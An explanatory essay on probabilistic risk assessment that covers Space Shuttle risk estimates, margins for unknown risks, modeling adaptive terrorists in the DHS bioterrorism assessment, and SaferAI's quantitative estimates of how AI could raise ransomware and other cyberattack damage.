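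Negating each part of a plan produces a list that covers every way the plan can fail, but the scenarios may be too broad to be useful. "The crossing fails" covers every failure of a rowboat trip, but estimating its frequency requires asking about waves, leaks and tired rowers, which the analyst may forget. The method also finds only departures from the plan. A power station that burns coal and emits carbon dioxide is working as designed, so the analyst will find the warming of the climate only if the description of success already includes "the climate stays the same".

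### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

The Shuttle is the best-documented case for comparing early estimates of a system's risk with what engineers believed after 30 years. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's final probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on the whole flight history, to estimate what the risk of losing the crew and vehicle had been at important points since the first launch in 1981.

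For the first flight, the answer was 1 in 12. Estimates made at the time were lower, some of them far lower. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the consulting firm J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgment in 1982 to estimate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax revised that work, making more use of data, and got about 1 in 35. NASA's figure before the Challenger accident was 1 in 10,000, as its director of shuttle operations, Bryan O'Connor, later acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

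Challenger broke up on the Shuttle's 25th flight, in January 1986. Hamlin found that the risk had hardly improved up to then, so each estimate can stand for all 25 flights:

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, before Challenger | 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Wiggins, upper end | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| Hamlin, in hindsight | 1 in 12 | 89% |

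The loss of Challenger is therefore strong evidence against the figures in the first two rows, but it does little to show which of the other two is more accurate. The 1 in 12 is a model estimate rather than a measurement. The people who built the model knew how both crews had died, and hindsight may have led them to rate those dangers too high. A press account of an internal NASA study, reposted on the space history website collectSPACE, gives slightly higher figures of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen.

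Hamlin also found that the risk fell in steps rather than a little with every flight. The biggest reductions came after the losses of Challenger and Columbia, when the causes were plain and NASA corrected them. By the end of the program, the risk was almost ten times lower than at the start. The assessments did not track these changes well. In 1998, one of them put the risk at 1 in 234, the lowest official estimate since Challenger, at about the time the new foam was making the Shuttle more dangerous.

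None of this quite proves the critic's point about missing scenarios, because the scenarios were known but the likelihoods assigned to them were wrong. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and they knew before Columbia that foam from the tank could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues call both dangers underappreciated rather than unknown, and blame overconfidence after earlier successes and models that nobody had tested over the full range of flight conditions.

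Flight software errors are a better example of scenarios missing from the list. James Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's main software, analyzed errors in it that had put crews at risk. Orr (2015) reports that this work led NASA to add the software to the Shuttle's risk assessment.

### Adding a margin

Engineers routinely keep reserves for cost, schedule and weight, because projects usually need more of all three than planned. Benjamin and colleagues want a reserve for risk too. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had already warned in its report for 2014 that the true risk of early flights of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk.

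To find out how large the margin should be, they looked at how quickly new systems became safer. Rockets first flown between 1957 and 1999 failed to reach orbit in 28% of their first five launches, on average. Over the rockets' whole histories, the failure rate was about 7%. For all the vehicles they studied in detail, the probability of failure halved after about 40 flights, as engineers found and removed hidden faults. They attribute most of the extra early failures to unknown or underappreciated risks, and a smaller part to known risks that later improvements reduced.

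| Vehicle | How it was developed | Early total risk divided by known risk | Suggested margin for similar projects, as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | From an earlier rocket, with its unreliable parts replaced | About 1 | About 1 |
| Atlas | Under moderately strong time pressure | About 3 | About 2 |
| Space Shuttle | With new technology, under significant time pressure | About 5 | About 4 |
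| Molniya and Soyuz | Under extreme time pressure | About 10 | Up to 9 |

A system that has flown at least 125 times, and whose failure rate has leveled off, needs no margin. They consider a margin of four times the known risk typical for a new and complex system. Suppose, as an invented example, that NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a first flight. If the unknown and underappreciated risks are four times the known ones, the total is five times the known risk, so the engineers must reduce the risk they calculate to 1 in 500.

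The margin is a multiple of the known risk, rather than a fixed amount, because good safety work often guards against more than the danger that prompted it. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's heat shield in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the same photographs could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails when a fix is narrow. An engineer who replaces one bad valve lowers the known risk but learns nothing about the rest of the spacecraft, yet the margin shrinks too because it is calculated from the known risk.

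The multiples are rough. For the Shuttle, one of the three engineers estimated what an assessment would have found without the two accidents by replacing the probabilities of booster failure and debris damage with recent ones, which describe a Shuttle that NASA had since redesigned. The older rockets had no assessments, so the "known" part of their risk is inferred from the shape of the failure record.

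Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, build the unknown causes into the fault tree. At each level where they have relevant experience, they add a branch called "unknown causes" through an OR gate. They then estimate the total probability of failure, P_T, from experience with similar systems, and the known part, P_K, from the ordinary tree. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is:

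P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

In their example, the total probability is about 0.3, judging by similar systems, and the fault tree accounts for 0.1, so the unknown causes have a probability of about 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. In a full analysis, each of these three numbers is replaced by a probability curve. The analyst also has to estimate what share of the total risk a fault tree usually accounts for, and uses this estimate to revise the total once the tree is finished.

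This is a sounder use of Bayes' theorem than the 1981 paper's zero count, because it includes failures of similar systems whether or not anyone had foreseen them. Launch vehicles, for example, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a fault tree that gives a new rocket a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure is suspect. This approach also gives proper weight to a run of successful flights, which makes a large hidden fault less likely but has little effect on an ordinary assessment.

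The method needs a total to start from. Everett and Dezfuli reply that someone with no belief about the total would have no grounds to suspect unknown causes. That is hard to accept, because a person faced with an entirely new kind of machine has good reason to expect surprises even with very little basis for saying how many.

### Whether ignorance is a kind of risk

Some scholars would leave the extra row without a number. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from past cases. A champagne maker, for example, loses a fairly constant share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone founding a new kind of business has no similar cases to count, a situation Knight called "uncertainty". He thought profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty, since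 nobody could insure against it.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, draws a further distinction in *Keep It Complex* (2010) between how firmly we know what could happen and how firmly we know how likely it is.

| | Firm knowledge of outcomes | Weak or disputed knowledge of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm knowledge of likelihoods** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Weak knowledge of likelihoods** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

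A reactor's "other" category belongs under ignorance, as did the effect of chlorofluorocarbons on the ozone layer. Chemists introduced these gases around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and nobody suggested for more than 40 years that they could destroy ozone. More careful estimates of the listed dangers, such as fire and poisoning, would not have revealed this one sooner. Stirling does not think probabilities are the right tool for such cases. He recommends watching for early signs of trouble, preferring reversible choices, and not depending on a single technology.

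A Bayesian can reply that the extra row has a clear probability even though its contents are unknown. Once the analysts fix their list, the statement "An accident that is not on this list will happen within ten years" will turn out true or false, and someone can compare its likelihood with that of a draw from Kaplan and Garrick's basket of numbered coupons, as with any other statement. People who refuse to name a probability still have to decide whether to build the plant, and their decision will imply that they consider a surprise likely enough, or bad enough, to matter.

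In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg published a well-known problem for this reply. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with this preference, because it would have to be below one half when red wins and above one half when black wins. Bayesians consider the preference a mistake, while those who side with Knight hold that the urns really are different and that a sensible person may care about the difference.

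For the extra row, the two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. A Bayesian can also value Stirling's precautions. A containment building holds in radioactivity whatever melted the core, so it is worth more if there is a fair chance of a meltdown from an unlisted cause. Even a rough estimate of that chance helps to decide how much to spend on the building. The estimate depends on having a relevant record. Engineers have records of thousands of reactor-years and rocket launches, including the surprises. A chemist in 1930 estimating the unlisted dangers of a new refrigerant would first have had to decide which earlier chemicals it resembled, and would have thought of the ones that caught fire or poisoned people.

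## Whether likelihoods can be given to people who plan and adapt

Even a complete list of scenarios would need a likelihood for each one, and Rasmussen's team had no convincing likelihood for sabotage. A saboteur can look at the defenses, and perhaps read the risk assessment, before deciding where to strike, so the likelihood of each scenario depends partly on what the defender does. Equipment failures differ in this respect, because reinforcing one pipe does not make another more likely to burst.

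Suppose a company owns two fuel depots, and someone is preparing a single attack on one of them. A successful attack on either would cost 100 million dollars (all figures are invented). The attacker will choose the depot where success is more likely, which is currently the northern one. The company can spend its whole security budget there or divide it between the two depots.

| Defense | Chance of success, north | Chance of success, south | Expected loss if the attack stays in the north (millions) | Expected loss if the attacker picks the weaker depot (millions) |
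|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 80 | 80 |
| All in the north | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Divided | 0.45 | 0.45 | 45 | 45 |

Analysts who assume that the attack will come in the north whatever the company does would expect the northern plan to save 60 million dollars. It saves only 20 million, because the attacker goes south instead. They would also recommend the northern plan over dividing the budget, which saves 35 million.

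### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Several American methods for deciding which sites to protect from terrorists use the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. The product is an expected loss. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objects that the three factors can be correlated, that risks calculated this way cannot be summed to give a total risk, that the scores cannot be used to find the best way to divide a budget, and that the terms are ambiguous.

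An attacker who waits for a good moment creates such a correlation. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is at least p. Suppose that a site's chance of falling to an attack takes a new value each day, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. An attacker with p = 0.5 strikes on the second day on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One with p = 0.9 strikes on the tenth day on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The site's average vulnerability is 0.5, so an analyst who enters 0.5 in the formula will underestimate either attacker's chance of success.

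The risks of individual sites do not add up to the total risk. If a city has two water pumps and either can supply everyone, losing one does no harm, so each pump scores close to zero, but losing both leaves the city without water. The scores are also a poor guide to spending because they rank sites by present risk, and the site with the highest score may be one that no affordable measure would make safer.

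### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in January 2006, according to the National Research Council, which reviewed it at the department's request. The method came directly from reactor studies. Richard Denning of Battelle, the contractor, also called the method "triplet analysis" in slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the review. He described the step from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward".

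The event tree had 17 stages, all listed in the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. The first stages covered how often terrorists would attack, which of eight kinds of target they would choose, which of 28 biological agents they would use, and how they would spread it. Later stages covered obtaining, producing and transporting the agent, with four chances for the authorities to stop the attack and one to detect it. In principle the tree had about a billion paths, but many ended early, for instance when terrorists failed to make the agent, and the largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

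Experts gave a probability curve for each outcome at each fork, whether the fork stood for a chance event, a terrorist's decision or a decision by the American government. The analysts drew random values from these curves 500 times for each agent and ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths.

The reviewers objected mainly to the forks where terrorists choose. The National Research Council wrote that the probability of an adversary taking a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same.

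The reviewers also raised mathematical objections unrelated to adversaries. DHS had divided all its results by an undisclosed constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. If better detectors cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published results would change. The formula for repeated attacks was also wrong, according to the reviewers. If terrorists have a 0.9 chance of getting away with each further attack after a first success, they should expect to carry out 10 in all, but the formula gave 1.25 and a later correction gave 91. DHS (2008) replied that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was a real mistake and that it had not affected the results.

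The reviewers wanted DHS to replace the probability curves with single probabilities, because only the mean of each curve affects the expected deaths. They acknowledged that this would give up the family of risk curves but said no analysis in the assessment used it. They advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

### What the reviewers proposed

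The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several ways to represent an adversary who makes choices. In red teaming, people play the terrorists and try to win, which can expose weaknesses but does not show how to divide a budget. In a decision tree drawn from the attacker's side, the terrorists always choose the option with the highest expected damage, while chance events and American actions are still given probabilities. The reviewers also suggested models from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

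Their most detailed proposal has three steps. The defender makes investments d that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the attack a that does the most damage, and the defender limits the damage with whatever measures m the investments have made possible. The best investments solve:

min over d, max over a, min over m, of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

An analyst solves it by working backward. The two depots have no third step, so the analyst starts by finding the attacker's best reply to each plan. That reply costs 60 million dollars if all the money goes north and 45 million if the company divides it, so the analyst recommends dividing the money. The calculation produces the attacker's choice, so nobody has to estimate it beforehand.

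DHS answered that its experts had discussed the terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before they gave their probabilities, so the probabilities already accounted for the adversary's intelligence. It also objected that the proposed models assume terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. A biological attack has many steps, and the government's own models could not always predict the result. In its view, the terrorists' own expectations are what matter, and no data on them exist. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2015) give this objection some support by concluding from behavioral evidence that terrorists are neither fully rational nor irrational.

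The reviewers called their approach conservative because terrorists who pursue some other aim will do no more damage than the model assumes. That is true, but preparing for the worst attack can waste money. If the attacker in the example could reach only the northern depot, dividing the budget would leave an expected loss of 45 million dollars, whereas spending it all in the north would leave 20 million.

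DHS also commissioned Barry Ezell, an Army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a center for research on terrorism risk, to poll seven specialists. Five of them, including Garrick, agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two, including Haimes, had reservations about using them alone and wanted to supplement them with other methods. The poll is weak support for the 2006 assessment, because the specialists did not necessarily know it and were responding to conclusions that Ezell and von Winterfeldt had written. Garrick and ten co-authors had already argued in *Confronting the risks of terrorism* (2004) for applying probabilistic risk assessment to terrorism, including the probabilities of attacks.

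DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations it found credible and substantiated. Brown and Cox complained in 2011 that DHS was still promoting expert estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

### The exchange of 2010 and 2011

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the bioterrorism assessment, defended probabilities of attack in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. In their earlier note for DHS, Ezell and von Winterfeldt had advised analysts to deal with adaptation by estimating the probabilities for the present defenses and then again for each new defense. Equipping airliners against shoulder-fired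 missiles, for example, should lower the probability that terrorists try to use such missiles at all. They admitted that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to judge, but thought that comparisons are easier. Many people would agree, for instance, that an attack with radioactive material is more likely than one with a nuclear bomb.

This answers the simple version of the complaint. In the depot example, an analyst who reconsiders after the company fortifies the north will expect the attack in the south instead and calculate the saving correctly. But if the company can adopt or reject each of ten security measures, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No expert could sensibly judge the probability of each attack under every combination, but a model of what the attacker wants can supply the probabilities for any of them.

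Brown and Cox replied that an adversary may use the estimates when choosing an attack. Suppose that experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The third attack is then the only one that can happen, so the attacker's response to the ranking has made it wrong. Another attacker might copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even one drawn at random.

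Secrecy would prevent both problems, but an attacker could still know more than the defender. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented record of attacks by elite and ordinary terrorists.

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

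For either kind of terrorist, method B works about twice as often as method A. But a defender who sees only the totals will think A is about four times as dangerous and guard against it. If the new defenses push attackers toward B, their success rate will roughly double. A pooled record can also mislead engineers, for example if a plant puts its best pumps in the hardest service, but the pumps will not switch to different service in response to what the engineers do.

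Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. They also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell had pointed to a government system for predicting crises with a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found crude models could come close to this standard by predicting, in effect, that things would stay as they were, which means they miss every new conflict.

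Brown and Bennett both had a stake in the dispute. Brown had served on the review committee and helped to write its three-step model, and Bennett had managed the method he was defending.

### Whether a choice can have a probability

The disagreement is over whether analysts may assign an attacker's choice a probability that reflects their own knowledge, or must model it as a choice. Brown and Cox's main example helps show the difference. An attacker has plan A, which would succeed with probability 0.3, and plan B, which would succeed with probability 0.6. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from both plans to 200,000.

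An attacker who knows only these figures will choose B, so the defender should protect against B alone. But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 0.6 chance that it would, and otherwise the attacker falls back on A. The expected deaths are then:

- defense against B alone: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000
- defense against both: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000

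Brown and Cox correctly conclude that an analyst who ignores the attacker's research will recommend the wrong defense. But they also model what the attacker might learn, and from that model they derive probabilities for the attacker's choice, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. They do not claim that such modeling is impossible.

The defender may not know whether the attacker can do the research. Let q be the probability that the attacker can. If the attacker cannot, the expected deaths are 60,000 with a defense against B alone and 120,000 with a defense against both. If the attacker can, they are 180,000 and 144,000. Averaged over the two cases, expected deaths are lower with the defense against both only if q is above 0.625. Brown and Cox would rather not rely on an estimate of q. They recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense with the smallest expected loss in the worst case.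 Here that is the defense against both, whatever q is.

If the defender has good reason to think q is only 0.1, the robust choice raises expected deaths from 72,000 to 122,400. The robust choice is easier to justify if the defender has no idea what q is. The dispute over the "other" category was similar.

Nothing in Kaplan and Garrick's idea of probability rules out a probability for somebody's choice. The people who put the rattlesnake in the mailbox had chosen to do it, but a friend who knew only that the man had enemies could still have said how likely an attack was. Kaplan and Garrick also attach risk to a course of action, so every possible defense d should have its own set of triplets:

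R(d) = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(d), xᵢ(d))}

An analyst who estimates pᵢ once and uses it for every d has misapplied the definition. The 2008 reviewers wrote that probability theory suited the task, and they recommended modeling the terrorists' decisions "in addition to using event trees".

Amundrud, Aven and Flage argued in the *Journal of Risk and Reliability* in 2017 that safety and security need only one definition of risk. The formula above is compatible with that view, as is Aven's definition, which does not require a probability of attack. But a shared definition does not give analysts a way to find pᵢ(d), which is harder to find for an attack than for a pipe failure.

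Likelihoods are hardest to assign when the attacker can learn them and change his plan. Suppose that a company has a northern depot worth 100 million dollars, a southern one worth 50 million, and one guard, who can stop any attack on the depot he is guarding. If the company announces that the north is the likely target and always posts the guard there, the attacker will go south. Game theory instead recommends choosing the guard's post at random each night, with a 2/3 chance of the north. An attack on the north then costs the company an average of 100 × 1/3, or about 33 million dollars, and an attack on the south costs the same, 50 × 2/3. The company could safely publish this policy, because the attacker gains nothing from knowing it.

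The same calculation gives a 1/3 chance that the attacker goes north, because only at that probability would the company have no reason to change its policy. This is the likelihood that would go into the table of triplets, but it is a sound prediction only if the attacker values the depots as the company does and reasons the same way. The guard's 2/3, by contrast, keeps the average loss to at most 33 million dollars whatever the attacker does.

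## Attempts to estimate scenarios, likelihoods and consequences for general-purpose AI

Criminals who break into computer networks also choose their targets and change their methods. One of the most detailed attempts to apply the set of triplets to general-purpose AI is about these criminals. General-purpose AI means models, such as the ones behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of tasks and that people use in ways the developers never specified. For example, a model that can write software for a hospital can also help someone write a program that locks the hospital out of its files.

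The companies that build such models have mostly measured what the models can do. They test for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and commit to certain precautions if a model shows such abilities. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk, argue that these tests measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. A test score includes neither the likelihood nor the amount of harm. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if anyone can download one while only a few vetted companies can use the other.

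Touzet and colleagues also complain that researchers usually either describe scenarios or estimate quantities, not both. Published scenarios rarely follow the whole chain from an AI model to a harm, and researchers tend to estimate whatever they already have a test for. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to build scenarios from steps they can estimate, and to account for how one step depends on another when estimating them.

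SaferAI has tried to do this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method intended for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They define each scenario by an attacker, a target and a method. The nine range from an amateur who diverts the payment of a company's invoice to a state agency that steals missile designs. For each scenario they calculate:

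annual damage = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. The product of the first three is the yearly frequency of successful attacks, so the formula gives a likelihood and a consequence for every scenario.

### Ransomware without AI

The scenario they document most fully concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. A group of about ten people with roughly a million dollars rents the ransomware from its makers. The group enters the network of a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a program exposed to the internet. It copies the company's confidential files, encrypts its data, and threatens to publish the copies.

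Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage such groups would do without useful help from AI. They take the steps from ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' tactics maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, and keep those whose failure would stop the attack. Their figures, which a cybersecurity expert reviewed, come from security companies' surveys, government reports and past cases.

| Step | 5th percentile | Most likely chance of success | 95th percentile |
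|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect confidential files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep in contact with the malicious code | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the data | 60% | 80% | 90% |

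Each chance assumes that the attackers have completed the step before, as on an event tree. Multiplying the middle column gives 0.064, so about one attempt in 16 succeeds. The other quantities are:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
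| Victim's recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |

The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 each. Ten groups making 200 attempts each, with a success rate of 6.4%, would succeed 128 times a year. At about $800,000 per successful attack, the damage comes to $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are weakly supported. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of groups by starting with an assumed 700 gangs and individuals who rent ransomware, then multiplying by the fractions that are large enough, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in this way. They use 40% for the fraction that use more than one form of extortion. They chose this figure because it was the most directly usable, but the reports they consulted gave figures from 30% to 96% for how often ransomware attacks involve stolen data.

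Murray and colleagues chose the number of attempts as a compromise between three calculations. First, a group of ten would have time for about 150 attempts a year. Second, it would need about 400 to collect a ransom every month, which they think would keep its members motivated. Third, records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year, which gives 350 attempts per group if one in ten succeeds. With their own success rate of 0.064, the third calculation would give about 550, which is above their range.

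They check the result against the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in ransoms in 2024. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they believe work in this business earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million. That is reassuringly close, but the check covers only part of the estimate, because the number of groups cancels out of the calculation and recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage, are not included.

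### From test scores to likelihoods

Murray and colleagues then estimate how these numbers would change if the attackers had AI. They use two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. For each factor in the formula, the researchers choose one benchmark and ask experts to imagine that criminals have unrestricted use of an AI model that can complete every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts estimate the factor at that level, then at the next.

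The benchmark tasks sometimes match the factors only loosely. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, for example, so they used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attackers can encrypt files. They concede that the ransom's size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made their estimates again. With ten factors and five levels, this meant 50 sets of estimates per person. To save work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

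The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of groups, than for probabilities. Some expected AI to bring in newcomers who could reuse old ransomware. Others replied that the main obstacle for newcomers is getting access rather than technical skill, because ransomware makers are selective about whom they rent to. LockBit, a well-known gang, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts thought gangs would make more attempts because automation would save them time, while others doubted that gangs would want the extra attention from the police.

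Some answers did not make sense. One expert gave a value only a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

To use these estimates, Murray and colleagues also had to place actual models on the scale, although models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from a system built on OpenAI's o3 model. Of 47 tasks ranked from easiest to hardest, it had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, so they looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. Since 1 + 2 + ... + 14 = 105, they treated the system as able to do the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect, and warn that they probably underestimated the best models of the time because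 the published scores were out of date.

Only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies had a panel of human experts. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### The simulation and its results

The researchers fit a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities with no natural maximum, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b, and a mean of:

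(a + 4m + b) / 6

With invented limits of 1 and 59 and a most likely value of 10, the mean number of groups would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 59)/6, or about 16.7. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends much further above 10 than below it. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, so it is not the average of the simulated results.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It does this 100,000 times. Taking all the values from one expert preserves the links between that person's beliefs. If one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, and another thinks it will change neither, the damage is multiplied by 4 or by 1, which averages 2.5. Averaging their answers for each factor first would give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Kaplan and Garrick's version of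 the calculation for dependent frequencies corrects the same kind of error.

Murray and colleagues report the results as multiples of the damage without AI, for two levels of AI ability. The first represents the best models of October 2025, and the second a model that can do every task in both benchmarks. At the first level, average damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios. It rises most for the amateur who diverts invoices, because AI can already gather information about people and write convincing emails to them. At the second level, the estimates are considerably higher. However, the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the rise in seven of the nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

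In the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appears to reduce the damage. The imaginary experts explained that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the researchers attribute part of the reduction to the AI model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. If the range for the number of groups shrank to between 5 and 15, the mean would fall from 16.7 to 10, a 40% drop, even if the best guess stayed at 10. The two reductions are therefore hard to take seriously as predictions.

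Both the human panel and the AI model estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Their probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6% on average, but the AI model's estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the AI model's figures for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were each half the human ones, its total would be an eighth of theirs. The human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the AI model did, in places more than ten times as large. The average from their estimates also lies above the middle half of the simulated results, so damage is below average in at least three-quarters of the runs, and a few very bad runs pull the average up.

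The researchers can also use the formula to divide an increase in damage among its causes. Suppose AI raises the chance of success in the ransomware scenario from 6.4% to 14.4% and doubles the number of attempts. The first change multiplies damage by 2.25, and the two together multiply it by 4.5, to about $460 million. Measured by logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the higher chance of success accounts for 54% of the increase and the extra attempts for 46%. In the actual results, no single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

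This is close to the 1981 definition, because each scenario is a described sequence of events and its likelihood is a frequency with a probability curve over its possible values. But the output is a curve for the average damage per year, not a risk curve, so it does not distinguish frequent ransoms from a rare, enormous blackout with the same average damage. Murray and colleagues recognize that decision makers may prefer the probability that harm will exceed a given amount, and that experts find it hard to include extreme events when they estimate an average. They also measure all harm in dollars, including harm from power-grid attacks that could kill people.

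The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the models, attackers have full access to AI, and defenders do not improve their defenses in response. The researchers hope that publishing numbers will let critics say which ones are wrong. Someone who thinks that police attention limits ransomware gangs can change the number of attempts and see how much the estimated risk changes, which would be impossible if the researchers had only called the risk "significant".

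### Bands instead of curves

Nine cyberattacks are a small part of what could go wrong with general-purpose AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is an attempt to search more widely. Its method starts from aspects of the AI system, including its capabilities (such as writing code), its knowledge of particular fields (such as chemistry) and its affordances, which are the opportunities its surroundings give it (such as an internet connection). Assessors ask what harm each aspect could cause or make possible. As with hierarchical holographic modeling, the aim is to help them find dangers beyond those already widely discussed.

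The assessors then trace pathways between an aspect of the system and harm to society, working in both directions as engineers do with event trees and fault trees. They combine this analysis with tests. For example, to assess whether a system might gain access to confidential information, they would list the routes it could take in theory and use test results to judge which ones work.

For the likelihood of each scenario, according to Murray and colleagues, the method suggests multiplying three probabilities:

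P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

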